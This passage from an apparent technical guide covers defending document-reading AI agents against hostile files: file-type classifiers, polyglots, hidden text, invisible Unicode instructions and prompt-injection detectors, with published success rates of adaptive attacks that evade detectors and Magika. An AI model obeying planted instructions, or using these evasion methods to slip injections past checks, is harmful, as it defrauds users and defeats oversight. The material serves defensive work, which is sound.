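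OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's terminal without filtering its commands, so hosted products may do better. The newest model in the test, GPT-5-mini, followed 58.3% of the instructions in tool output. Anthropic reports much lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a different test of prompt injection, about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. The two tests use such different attacks and surrounding software that comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the newer model.

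## Identifying what type of file has arrived

The Tika flaw affected PDFs with XFA forms, and the Unstructured flaw affected saved Outlook messages. A host that identifies a file's format before opening it can reject files in formats it doesn't need and send the rest to a suitable parser.

### Four sources of a file's type

A file's extension and MIME type are declared types, which a person or program assigned to it. Software can also infer a detected type from the file's contents, using byte signatures or a learned classifier.

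| Source | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| File extension, such as `.pdf` | Whoever names the file | Anyone can change it or leave it off |
| Declared MIME type | The program that sends or serves the file | The program may copy the extension, guess wrongly or use an unusual name for the right format |
| Byte signatures | The tool's maintainers write the rules, and the sender writes the bytes | Many text formats have no fixed signature, and a sender can add a misleading one |
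| Learned classifier | The developer chooses the training files and thresholds, and the sender writes the bytes | It makes mistakes on unfamiliar files, and a sender can alter a file to mislead it |

The sender of an emailed invoice controls its bytes as well as both declared types, including any that MCP's `mimeType` field passes on, so a type detected from the bytes is not independent evidence. But bytes are harder to falsify than a name. An attacker can easily rename a Windows program `invoice.pdf`, but the program will not run without the bytes that Windows expects at the start. An attacker who disguises the contents has to keep the file working in the software it is meant to exploit.

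Many binary formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, which programmers call magic bytes. PDFs typically begin with `%PDF-` and a version number, and Windows programs begin with `MZ`. The Unix `file` command, which dates from the early 1970s, checks a file against a large set of rules for recognizing such sequences. The rules and matching code are in libmagic, a library that many other tools use.

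Signatures are less useful for text. A Python program can begin with almost any line, so libmagic searches for typical phrases instead. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which `file` correctly identifies a line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign, and otherwise reports plain ASCII text.

Formats built on other formats are also hard to identify. Java programs, modern Word documents and Excel workbooks are all ZIP archives, so a rule that checks only the opening bytes can't tell them apart. Most signature-based tools have to look inside the archive to do so.

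### How Magika classifies a file

Magika is a learned classifier that Google released as open-source software in early 2024. Google uses it in Gmail and Google Drive, among other products. The version that Fratantonio and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. It ignores any whitespace at the beginning and end of the file.
2. It takes 512 bytes from the start, 512 from the exact middle and 512 from the end. If the file is too short, it fills the gaps with a special padding value.
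3. A neural network processes these 1,536 bytes and assigns a probability to each of 113 types.
4. Magika compares each probability with a threshold for that type and selects the most probable type that exceeds its own threshold.
5. If no type does, Magika returns a generic label. It chooses "text" or "unknown" according to whether the network's best guess was a text format or a binary one.

The network is small, with about 1 MB of parameters, and runs on an ordinary processor. It converts each byte into 128 numbers, combines neighbouring bytes in groups of four and computes features for each group. For each feature, it keeps the highest value found in any group and calculates the probabilities from those values. To add a format, Google collects example files and retrains the network rather than writing rules.

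The thresholds differ because the network's probabilities are more reliable for some file types than for others. A probability of 0.80 was enough to identify HTML, but the same threshold gave poor results for PDF. Fratantonio and colleagues set each threshold on a separate collection of files, fixing precision at 99% and then choosing the setting with the highest recall. A host can use other settings, since the current software offers high-confidence, medium-confidence and best-guess modes, according to the project's documentation, Google's *Magika*.

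The software can also return the network's original guess alongside the final label. If a file is labelled "unknown", a host can then log that the network's best guess was, say, a Windows program. The high-confidence mode seems safer for deciding whether to open a file, provided the host does not treat "unknown" as permission to open it. Guesslang, an older classifier for programming languages, has no "unknown" label and assigns a language even to random text.

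### The original evaluation

Fratantonio and colleagues tested Magika and four existing tools on about 1.2 million files, roughly 10,000 of each type. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both rates are high. With a precision of 99% and a recall of 50%, for example, it is about 66%. The table gives averages across types, along with the time per file when each tool processed 1,130 files in one batch on a single processor core:

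| Tool | Types supported | F1, supported types | F1, all 113 types | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 97 | 84% | 72% | 0.75 ms |
| `file`, MIME output | 91 | 88% | 70% | 0.67 ms |
| exiftool | 52 | 87% | 39% | 6.36 ms |
| trid | 91 | 87% | 70% | 51.57 ms |
| guesslang | 29 | 77% | 19% | 307.66 ms |
| Magika | 113 | 99% | 99% | 5.77 ms |

Magika's advantage was mostly on text formats. On the binary formats it supported, `file` with MIME output averaged 96%, and both tools scored 100% on PDFs after rounding. On text formats, `file` averaged under 70%, and its F1 was 1% for PowerShell, a scripting language that attackers often use on Windows. A company that accepts only PDFs and common image formats would therefore gain little accuracy by replacing libmagic, but one that needs to recognise scripts would gain a lot.

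The difference in speed hardly matters to an agent. At these rates, Magika would classify 10,000 invoices in about 58 seconds and `file` in under eight. Starting Magika separately each time raises its time to about 87 ms per file, which is probably still short compared with the time a language model takes to read an invoice.

One file in the speed test made exiftool hang indefinitely, and Fratantonio and colleagues had to replace the file. A type detector, like a parser, reads untrusted bytes, so a host should isolate it in the same way and limit its running time.

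### Newer versions and competitors

The first stable version of Magika identifies more than 200 file types, up from 113, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). Google rewrote this version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The new types include Jupyter notebooks and PyTorch model files, both of which can contain code. Magika can also now distinguish JSON from JSONL, in which each line is a separate record. Google reports about 99% average precision and recall on its own test set.

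Google could not find thousands of real examples of some rare formats, so it used its Gemini model to translate existing files into them. These synthetic files may lack the oddities of real ones, which leaves some doubt about how well Magika recognises these formats in practice.

Three researchers, two of them solely at the security company CrowdStrike, compared Magika 1.0.1 with their own classifier for text formats, called Labeler. As Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, explain, Labeler reads up to 4 KB from each end of a file and divides it into words and symbols before classifying it. A keyword such as `define` therefore reaches the network as a unit, whereas Magika processes separate bytes. F1 on files from public code collections was:

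| Type | Labeler | Magika 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average across types | 98% | 91% |
| Python | 99% | 97% |
| JSON | 98% | 93% |
| XML | 99% | 89% |
| CSV | 94% | 84% |
| HTML | 94% | 63% |
| Plain text | 79% | 31% |

Labeler supports 54 file types, including four that Magika does not. It took 1.05 ms per file, compared with 3.85 ms for Magika, even though Labeler was limited to one processor core and Magika was not.

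Magika's scores for HTML and plain text are far below the 94% and 84% in its original evaluation. The test files and the list of possible labels had both changed, so the lower scores do not show that Magika got worse. Nandan and colleagues point out that files named `.txt` in software projects often contain code or configuration commands. A classifier that labels such a file as code is marked wrong in this test, though that label might be more useful to a host than "plain text".

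*MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) tests a new classifier of the same name against Magika 1.1 on 1,024 files, treating libmagic's labels as correct. MimeLens agreed with the labels 82.9% of the time and Magika 72.2%, but the results varied widely by file type. Magika matched the labels for every GIF image and PHP script, while MimeLens matched about a fifth of each. For C programs, MimeLens matched 68% and Magika only 4%. Bommarito cautions that the test measures how well a classifier imitates libmagic, rather than how often it is right.

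In all three evaluations, the researchers' own classifier scored highest on files from the same sources as its training data. The other classifiers had been trained on different files or followed different labelling conventions. A company choosing a classifier would learn more by testing each one on a few thousand of its own documents than by comparing the published averages.

### What the test files left out

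The 99% figure measures performance on files that don't disguise their type. Fratantonio and colleagues took each file's true type from its extension, then discarded binary files that lacked the expected magic bytes. They also dropped any sample from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that an antivirus engine had flagged, because malicious files were more likely to obscure their type. This made the labels more reliable, but it also excluded many of the files that a host would most want to catch, such as a Windows program named `invoice.pdf`.

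Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of a large file, which is about 0.15% of a 1 MB document. This is usually enough to identify a file that nobody has disguised, since the header and other characteristic structures tend to be near the beginning or end. But the rest of the file cannot affect the result, and anyone can work out in advance which bytes Magika will read.

The sampling method also assumes a complete file. Bommarito gave several tools only the first 1.4 KB of each of 498 files, as a network monitor might receive them. Magika identified 58.8% correctly and libmagic 73.9%. Both identified only around 10% correctly when given 4 KB blocks from random places on a disk, nearly all from the middle of a file. A host that checks uploads as they arrive should wait for the whole file before relying on Magika's result.

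Some of the lowest scores in the original evaluation were for formats that agents commonly read instructions from. F1 was 92% for Markdown (the format of AGENTS.md and SKILL.md), 94% for HTML and 84% for generic text. The competing results do not establish how well current classifiers handle Markdown, because Labeler has no Markdown category.

How much these errors matter for security depends on how the host treats each type. Confusing Markdown with plain text changes nothing if the host passes both to the model in the same way. Mistaking HTML for plain text is more serious, because an HTML converter may remove comments and hidden elements, whereas a host that treats the file as plain text would give the model the whole source. The host could avoid relying on the distinction by applying the stricter treatment to every text file.

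### Files altered to mislead the classifier

Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might deliberately mislead Magika and left the problem to later work. In October 2025, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, published a test of such attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable*. They made small changes to files in seven common formats, including PDF, Word and Excel, while keeping the files valid. Changing at most 13 bytes produced a wrong label in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, every attempt succeeded.

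The researchers then tried the attack on Gmail, with Google's permission and using only their own accounts. Gmail uses Magika as one of several ways to decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. They altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognised it, and Gmail delivered it.

They also had to remove the file's extension for this to work, because Gmail blocked attachments ending in `.exe` immediately and seemed to send anything ending in `.pdf` to its PDF scanner, whatever label Magika gave it. A declared type can therefore be useful even though the sender controls it, as long as the host uses it only to add checks. For example, the host can run the PDF scanner if either the name or the contents suggest a PDF.

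A private copy of the model, retrained from a different random starting point, offered some protection. Attacks prepared on one copy and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time against a different copy, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the exact model. But an attacker could close much of that gap by training several copies and finding changes that misled all of them. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence, which Google now uses in Gmail. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

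The defence depends on keeping parts of the production system secret, so a company that downloads the public model does not get the same protection. The experiments used the version with 113 file types, so the exact figures may differ for newer releases.

To get past a host that refuses mismatched files, an attacker would have to make some other kind of file look like a PDF to Magika, while keeping it dangerous to whatever later opened it. Making Magika mislabel a real PDF would only get the file refused. The published rates appear to count any wrong label as a success, so they may overstate how often attackers could obtain the particular label they need.

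### Polyglot files

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once. This is possible because programs look for their format in different places and often ignore data they do not recognise. An image viewer normally starts at the beginning of a file and may ignore extra data after the picture. A program that opens ZIP archives finds the list of contents near the end and accepts other data before it. Both programs can therefore open a file with a picture at the front and an archive at the back.

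If a classifier labels such a file as an image, the label is true but incomplete. Magika returns only one type. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that users could instead examine the several types Magika rates most probable, but did not test whether this would reveal polyglots.

The incomplete label matters for an agent because more than one program may open the same file. A converter might treat the file as an image, and code that the model writes later might unpack it as an archive. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025) lists web interfaces for generative AI among the systems at risk.

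*Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of that study, recounts a demonstration that resembles invoice fraud. A researcher made a payment request that was valid both as a PDF and as a TIFF image, with a much larger sum in the image. The victim opened the PDF and signed it digitally. Changing the extension then caused the bank's computer to open the image, and the signature remained valid because the file's bytes had not changed. An accounts department could face a similar problem if the manager's software and the agent's converter read the same file as different formats.

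Criminals use the technique too. In a survey that ended in January 2023, Koch and colleagues found 30 polyglot files and 15 attacks that used one, including attacks linked to the North Korean group Lazarus. Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) reports that such files have become more common in recent years. In one real case it describes, a shortcut opened the same file twice. A browser displayed it as a harmless web page, and Windows loaded it as a malicious program library.

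Koch and colleagues built a dataset of polyglots modelled on the real ones and trained a neural network, PolyConv, to find them. They compared it with five existing tools on two tasks: deciding whether a file was a polyglot, and naming every format it contained. They left trid out of the second comparison because it lists many speculative formats. The F1 scores were:

| Task | PolyConv | Best existing tool |
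|---|---|---|
| Detecting polyglots | 99.20% | 93.32% (polyfile) |
| Naming all the formats | 99.47% | 83.74% (polydet) |

The existing tools mostly failed by missing polyglots, not by raising false alarms. An earlier study, *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files*, had already found these tools unreliable. The best models it trained reached a recall of about 95%.

PolyConv's scores are harder to interpret than they look, because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. If F1 counts polyglots as the positive cases, as is usual, a detector that flagged every file would have scored 97.7%, well above the best existing tool's score. PolyConv's F1 of 99.20% corresponds to about 3,400 errors. If all of them were false alarms, it would have flagged about a third of the ordinary files.

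The actual false-positive rate was probably much lower, since the detector scored 0.99998 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall across all thresholds. But an accounts department would need the rate itself to estimate how many good invoices the detector would delay.

The 13 formats in the dataset do not include PDF or modern Office documents, and Koch and colleagues do not claim that PolyConv works on formats outside its training data. A sender could also hide the second format in a very large file, beyond the detector's input limit.

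Rebuilding a file avoids the need to detect the second format. Koch and colleagues wrote a tool, ImSan, that loads an image and writes a new file containing only what is needed to display it. They ran it on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots and confirmed by inspection that it had removed the extra content from all of them. ImSan has to open the hostile image, so they recommend running it in isolation. Rebuilding PDFs and Office documents is harder because their legitimate content is more varied.

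### Using the verdict

Suppose the accounts agent's host has both a declared and a detected type for each attachment. It could apply rules like these:

| Declared type | Detected type | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | PDF | Open with the PDF parser |
| PDF | Windows program | Refuse |
| PDF | Unknown | Hold for a person to check |
| Plain text | HTML | Treat as HTML and remove hidden elements |
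| ZIP | Word document | Treat as Word if the host accepts Word files |
| `text/xml` | `application/xml` | Accept, since both names mean XML |

The last rule is necessary because one format can have several names. XML has two valid MIME types, and `file` changed the name it gives Windows programs between versions 5.41 and 5.44. In Bommarito's test, Magika agreed with libmagic 65.3% of the time when the names had to match exactly, and 72.2% when equivalent names counted as the same. A host that only compared the two strings would have treated those equivalent names as mismatches.

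Refusing mismatches can also block genuine files when the classifier is wrong. Magika's F1 for PDFs rounds to 100%, so it is at least 99.5%. If precision was perfect, recall could have been as low as 99.0%, and a strict host might then refuse as many as 100 of 10,000 genuine PDF invoices. The real number is probably smaller, but a company should have someone review mismatches before it starts rejecting them automatically.

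Once the host has accepted a type, it should open the file with the parser for that type, without detecting the type again. General toolkits such as Tika normally detect the format themselves, so a host that checks a file with one tool and opens it with another may get different results. Nandan and colleagues note that Tika can now use Magika for detection, which would let a company use the same classifier for both steps. The host would also have to limit what the code interpreter does with the original file, or give it only a rebuilt copy.

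The detected file type can also determine which scanner examines a file. Specialised malware scanners are slow, so large services can't run all of them on every file. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends Gmail's Office document scanners several million files a day that older detection methods would have missed. An accounts department handles far fewer files, so it could run several scanners on each and depend less on a single label.

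None of these uses lets the host determine whether a file's text is safe for a model to read. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder was Markdown, and its extension was correct. The mismatched PDFs that Liu and Ming built were still PDFs. A perfect classifier would have labelled all of these files correctly and found no mismatch with their extensions. Magika also could not find the hostile sentence in a typical PDF by accident, because it reads only 1,536 raw bytes and PDFs usually compress their text. A host can look for such a sentence only after extracting the text.

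## Detecting hidden content and embedded instructions

A genuine PDF can still contain a script, an attachment or a sentence intended for the model. A host can examine the file's structure for content that a person would not see. It can also run an injection classifier, which estimates from the wording whether a text contains instructions to the agent. Most hosts would need both, because the structural check would not find a command in visible text, and the classifier may not flag hidden text that contains no command.

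### Checks on the file's structure

| Check | Input | Output | What it catches | Legitimate content it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing active content | The original file | A list of macros, scripts, attachments and external links | Code, nested files and addresses that the host did not expect | None, unless the host removes or blocks what it finds |
| Removing invisible characters | Extracted text | The same text without those characters | Instructions in characters that screens do not show | Some emoji, Persian and Indian scripts, watermarks |
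| Comparing text with the page | The file and its extracted text | Passages that are in the text but not on the page | White, tiny, covered or off-page text, and altered fonts | None, though tiny print and unusual letters cause false alarms |
| Rebuilding the file | The original file | A new file with permitted elements only | Scripts, metadata, second formats and, if the tool redraws the page, hidden text | Formulas, links, form fields and digital signatures |

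A program can list a file's active content by parsing the file, without running anything in it. For a Word document, it unpacks the ZIP archive and looks for macros and links to outside addresses. For a PDF, it looks for scripts and embedded files. The list needs interpreting, because ordinary files contain these things too. Some European electronic invoices, for example, are PDFs with an embedded XML copy of the data, so a host that rejected every PDF with an embedded file would reject these invoices.

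Hidden data is also too common to prove an attack. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined nearly 40,000 PDFs published by security agencies. The agencies had cleaned only 24% of them before publication, and only 8% to the most thorough standard.

A host can test whether a browser would display each piece of text on a web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) treats text as hidden if, for instance, it has too little contrast with its background or lies under another element. The study found 851 injections in elements no more than one pixel wide or high, and 281 in elements that the page's styles kept off the screen.

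Invisible characters need a separate check because they survive conversion to plain text. The Unicode standard includes a block that duplicates ordinary keyboard characters in a form that virtually no font displays. Several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). An invoice rarely needs them, so a host can usually delete every character in the block. The paper also proposes a legitimate use, in which teachers invisibly mark an assignment to find out who pasted it into a chatbot.

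Deleting every unusual character would damage legitimate text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 of them invisible. The others displayed a sign or changed the layout, such as the text direction. Persian spelling and many emoji depend on some invisible characters. A host could pass on the cleaned copy and keep the original so that someone can check what it removed.

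### Comparing extracted text with the page

A host could look separately for white letters, tiny letters and every other way of hiding text, but an attacker might find one that was not on its list. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, avoids this by comparing what a parser extracts with what is visible. The tool works on PDFs and web pages:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and searches each block for passages close in meaning to ten typical phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions.
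2. For each block with a match, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and draws that area as an image.
3. It applies optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters back into text.
4. It compares the two versions and raises an alarm if the suspicious passage is missing from the OCR text.

The OCR software that Murray used could read near-white letters on a white page, which a person might miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

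PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly CVs and research papers, and did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. It flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, all by mistake, for a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Letters outside the English alphabet caused two of these errors, and very small print caused the other.

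The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because the test contained few instructions with unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases like those on PhantomLint's own list. PhantomLint would also never compare a hidden bank account number in an invoice with the page, because the number resembles none of the ten phrases on the list. Comparing all the text would fix this, but every OCR mistake could then cause a false alarm. An accounts department might instead compare only the fields it acts on, such as the account number and the total.

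Scanning time is another constraint. On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the other collection, which was mostly short CVs. At 44 seconds each, scanning 10,000 invoices on one such laptop would take about five days.

### Rebuilding the file

A host can make a new file from only the elements it permits, instead of searching the original for unwanted content. Security companies call this method content disarm and reconstruction. Koch and colleagues built an image tool that uses it against polyglots.

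Dangerzone, a free tool that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains for journalists, handles more than 20 file types, including Office documents. It converts a document to PDF and turns each page into pixels inside a sandbox without network access. It then assembles the images into a new PDF and uses OCR to make the text searchable, as *How to open a suspicious document or app* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026) explains. In *Making electronic documents safer to work with* (Freedom of the Press Foundation), the tool's developer, Micah Lee, compares this to printing a document and scanning it back in.

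The original's metadata, off-page text, macros and scripts disappear, but a visible instruction for the agent to email a contract remains because it is part of the page.

The process also removes things an accounts department may want, such as a spreadsheet's formulas or the digital signature that could have confirmed who sent a PDF. OCR may also misread a digit in an account number. The host would therefore have to check any signature on the original first, and keep that original where the agent cannot open it.

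A tool can preserve more of a document by copying permitted elements, such as paragraphs and tables, instead of converting the page to an image. But white text in an ordinary paragraph would survive unless the tool also checked its colour.

### How an injection classifier reaches a decision

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of clean and injected text. It gives each piece of text a score, typically between 0 and 1. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the host blocks any text that scores above a threshold and forwards the rest unchanged. The classifier normally does not receive the user's request or the file's layout, so a sentence gets the same score whether it was printed in bold or hidden in white text on a white background.

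Most of these models can take only a short text at a time. The detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a few pages at most. Meta's Prompt Guard divides longer texts into 512-token segments. Sheltron uses 1,024-token windows that overlap by 256 tokens, so a sentence split at the end of one window normally appears whole in the next. For both, Liu gave the whole text the highest score of any part. For the other detectors, Liu cut off text beyond the limit, so an instruction at the end of a long contract would have gone unchecked.

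Scoring a file by its highest-scoring segment makes false alarms more likely in long files. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of clean 20-segment contracts (1 − 0.99²⁰). A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate on whole files.

It is hard to choose a good threshold for a detector. Shire and Kim trained a detector that reached an F1 above 98% on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related subjects. No threshold on any of the three kinds of detector they tested gave an F1 of at least 95% while flagging 10% or fewer of those harmless texts. The texts were deliberately difficult, so a detector would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary documents such as invoices. The best threshold for one kind of detector also ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs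 that differed only in their random starting point, so an old threshold may no longer work after a company updates its detector.

A host can instead ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection, and can tell the model what the user requested. The wording of the question has a large effect on the results. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the question. The version with the lowest recall flagged 1.4% of clean texts, and the one with the highest flagged 18.9%.

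### Blocking the file or removing a passage

When a detector flags an invoice, the host can block it, which keeps the attack from the model but leaves someone in accounts to process the invoice by hand. The host can instead remove the suspect passage and give the model the rest, which lets the agent finish its work. The aims of removal in *PISanitizer* (2025) include taking out the injected text quickly and keeping the document useful.

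*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that labels each token as injected or clean and deletes the injected ones. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a language model receives the user's task and a tool's output, and rewrites the output in the same format without any instructions unrelated to the task. Rewriting is more flexible than deleting tokens, but the rewriting model has to read the hostile text and could be misled by it.

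*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules, with no model, to replace suspicious text with a harmless placeholder. One rule replaces any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number. This would stop a common kind of invoice fraud, but it would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that had changed banks. When a sentence addresses the agent about its task, another rule removes everything from that point to the end of the tool's output. If such a sentence appeared at the top of an invoice, the rule would also remove the total.

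Blocking a file makes a false alarm obvious because the file, such as an invoice, does not get processed. Wrongly removing a passage is easier to miss because the agent may still complete its task using the incomplete document. The host should therefore tell the user when it removes something and let them see the original.

### What the measurements show

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. To obtain clean examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every changed output as injected. BIPIA, an older test, contains emails, tables and programming questions.

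The table shows five of the detectors. Tasks wrongly blocked are those with at least one clean output that the detector flagged at its default threshold. For recall, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of clean texts:

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks wrongly blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
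| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo, where it gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible injection score. Its public training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains much of the difference. Horizon-Labs's training data had no known overlap with any of the tests, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

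These recall figures are optimistic, because Liu chose each threshold and measured false alarms on the same clean texts. The AgentDojo threshold also depended on only about six of 585 clean outputs. Nearly all the detectors did badly on instructions to perform a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. In BIPIA, no detector except PIGuard found more than 39% of these instructions.

Other studies report very different figures for the same product. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports 88.8% recall and a 7.0% false-positive rate for ProtectAI's classifier on retrieved documents. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that version 2 of the classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of clean texts. Either result alone could mislead a buyer about how the classifier would perform on invoices.

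Giving a detector information about the file's structure can help. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also ran Prompt Guard on the text of their artificial PDFs, and it found only 25% of the hidden instructions. Detectors that used only the structure did better but were still weak. The detector that combined text and structure missed only two files but raised 78 false alarms. Its published accuracy implies that practically all of these came from clean PDFs that the researchers had built to resemble the injected ones. Its false-positive rate was about 8% on those lookalikes, compared with almost zero on the untouched originals. It also could not recognise instructions spelled out by the arrangement of other text, and it ranked injected and clean files worse than chance in those cases.

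Web pages provide the largest recent test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, mostly using injections from real websites. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. The next table compares it with two of the other approaches. The recall figures for the web pages follow from the published accuracy and false-positive rates:

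| Method | Test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 113 real documents with hidden instructions; 3,257 papers for false alarms | 100% | 0.09% | 44–68 seconds per document on a laptop |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 18,350 web pages, as HTML | 98% | 1.4% | $0.18 per 1,000 pages |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked to classify | The same web pages | 97% | 14.3% | Within $19–181 per 1,000 pages, the range for leading models |

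BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same source. It did worse on Markdown versions of the same pages, flagging 7.4% of the clean ones. The low price matters more than the small difference in recall, because a host could screen 10,000 pages a day for about $2 instead of $190 to $1,800.

There is much less evidence on business documents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a detector that combines rules with other signals on 50 artificial business documents. The detector caught 22 of 30 injections written in the polite tone of the surrounding text and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean documents. It caught all six attempts to extract data but only one of six requests to reveal the agent's own instructions. The sample is small, but the wording of the injections is closer to what a fraudulent supplier might write than the blunt commands in many larger tests.

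### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 files a day and 10 of them contain injections. Its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 of the injected files on an average day and wrongly flags 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 clean ones. That makes about 109 alarms, of which 9.5 are right, so the precision is about 9%. In general:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

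Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of files that contain injections. When b is very small, improving recall hardly helps. Even a detector with perfect recall would have a precision of about 9% in this example. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

PhantomLint's measured false-alarm rate of 0.092% is just below that level, but it is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.27%. With 95% recall, precision would then be between roughly 26% and 83%. A company would have to run its detector on many thousands of clean files to know whether it is good enough.

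Chen and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They began with about 1.09 million web pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Three language models then reviewed each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages were judged to contain an injection in at least four of the six reviews.

A host can reduce the work by using a detector that needs little compute to decide which files need a second check. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of real injections and 10% of false alarms. The 109 alarms would shrink to about 19, and nearly half of them would be real injections, but overall recall would fall from 95% to 85.5%. This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same words.

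Anthropic uses detectors called probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes text. The paper warns that probes can learn to react to a text's position, length or formatting instead of the injection. They then flag harmless text with the same features, and each false alarm leads to another check. Better training examples reduced the problem in both probes and ordinary text classifiers.

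### Repeated attempts

The detector misses 5% of injections, and an attacker can raise the chance of getting one through by sending more files. If 20 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification, as it is for attempts on an agent. The result is too high if the attacker keeps sending the same file and too low if they learn from each failure.

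Both kinds of error appear in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, although it measured whether agents followed injections and did not involve detectors. They made up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks and revised the injection after every failure:

| Agent | Success at first attempt | Predicted after 64 independent attempts | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
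| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but was much more vulnerable to an attacker who kept revising the attack. On many tasks, Sonnet 5 apparently resisted every revision the attacker tried. A company worried about persistent attackers would therefore have ranked the two agents in the wrong order if it had relied on a single-attempt rate.

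### What happens when attackers adapt

Most published detection rates come from fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who revised their text for each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

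Four of the 12 defenses were detectors. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several detectors did not stop the attack. Human participants in a competition also defeated every detector. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office requests, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many legitimate documents.

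The automated attacker received the detector's score after each attempt, which a supplier normally would not. Not having the scores may not stop an attacker if the company uses a public detector, because the attacker can download it and practise on it in private.

Later tests confirm that the published rates are fragile, but they also show that attacks rewritten to avoid detection succeed less often. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), almost every attack passed two popular detectors after rewriting. The original attacks succeeded against the target model 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those rewritten to pass Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% for those rewritten to pass ProtectAI's detector.

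A detector can also appear effective because it prevents the agent from working. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on tasks involving GitHub, with these results:

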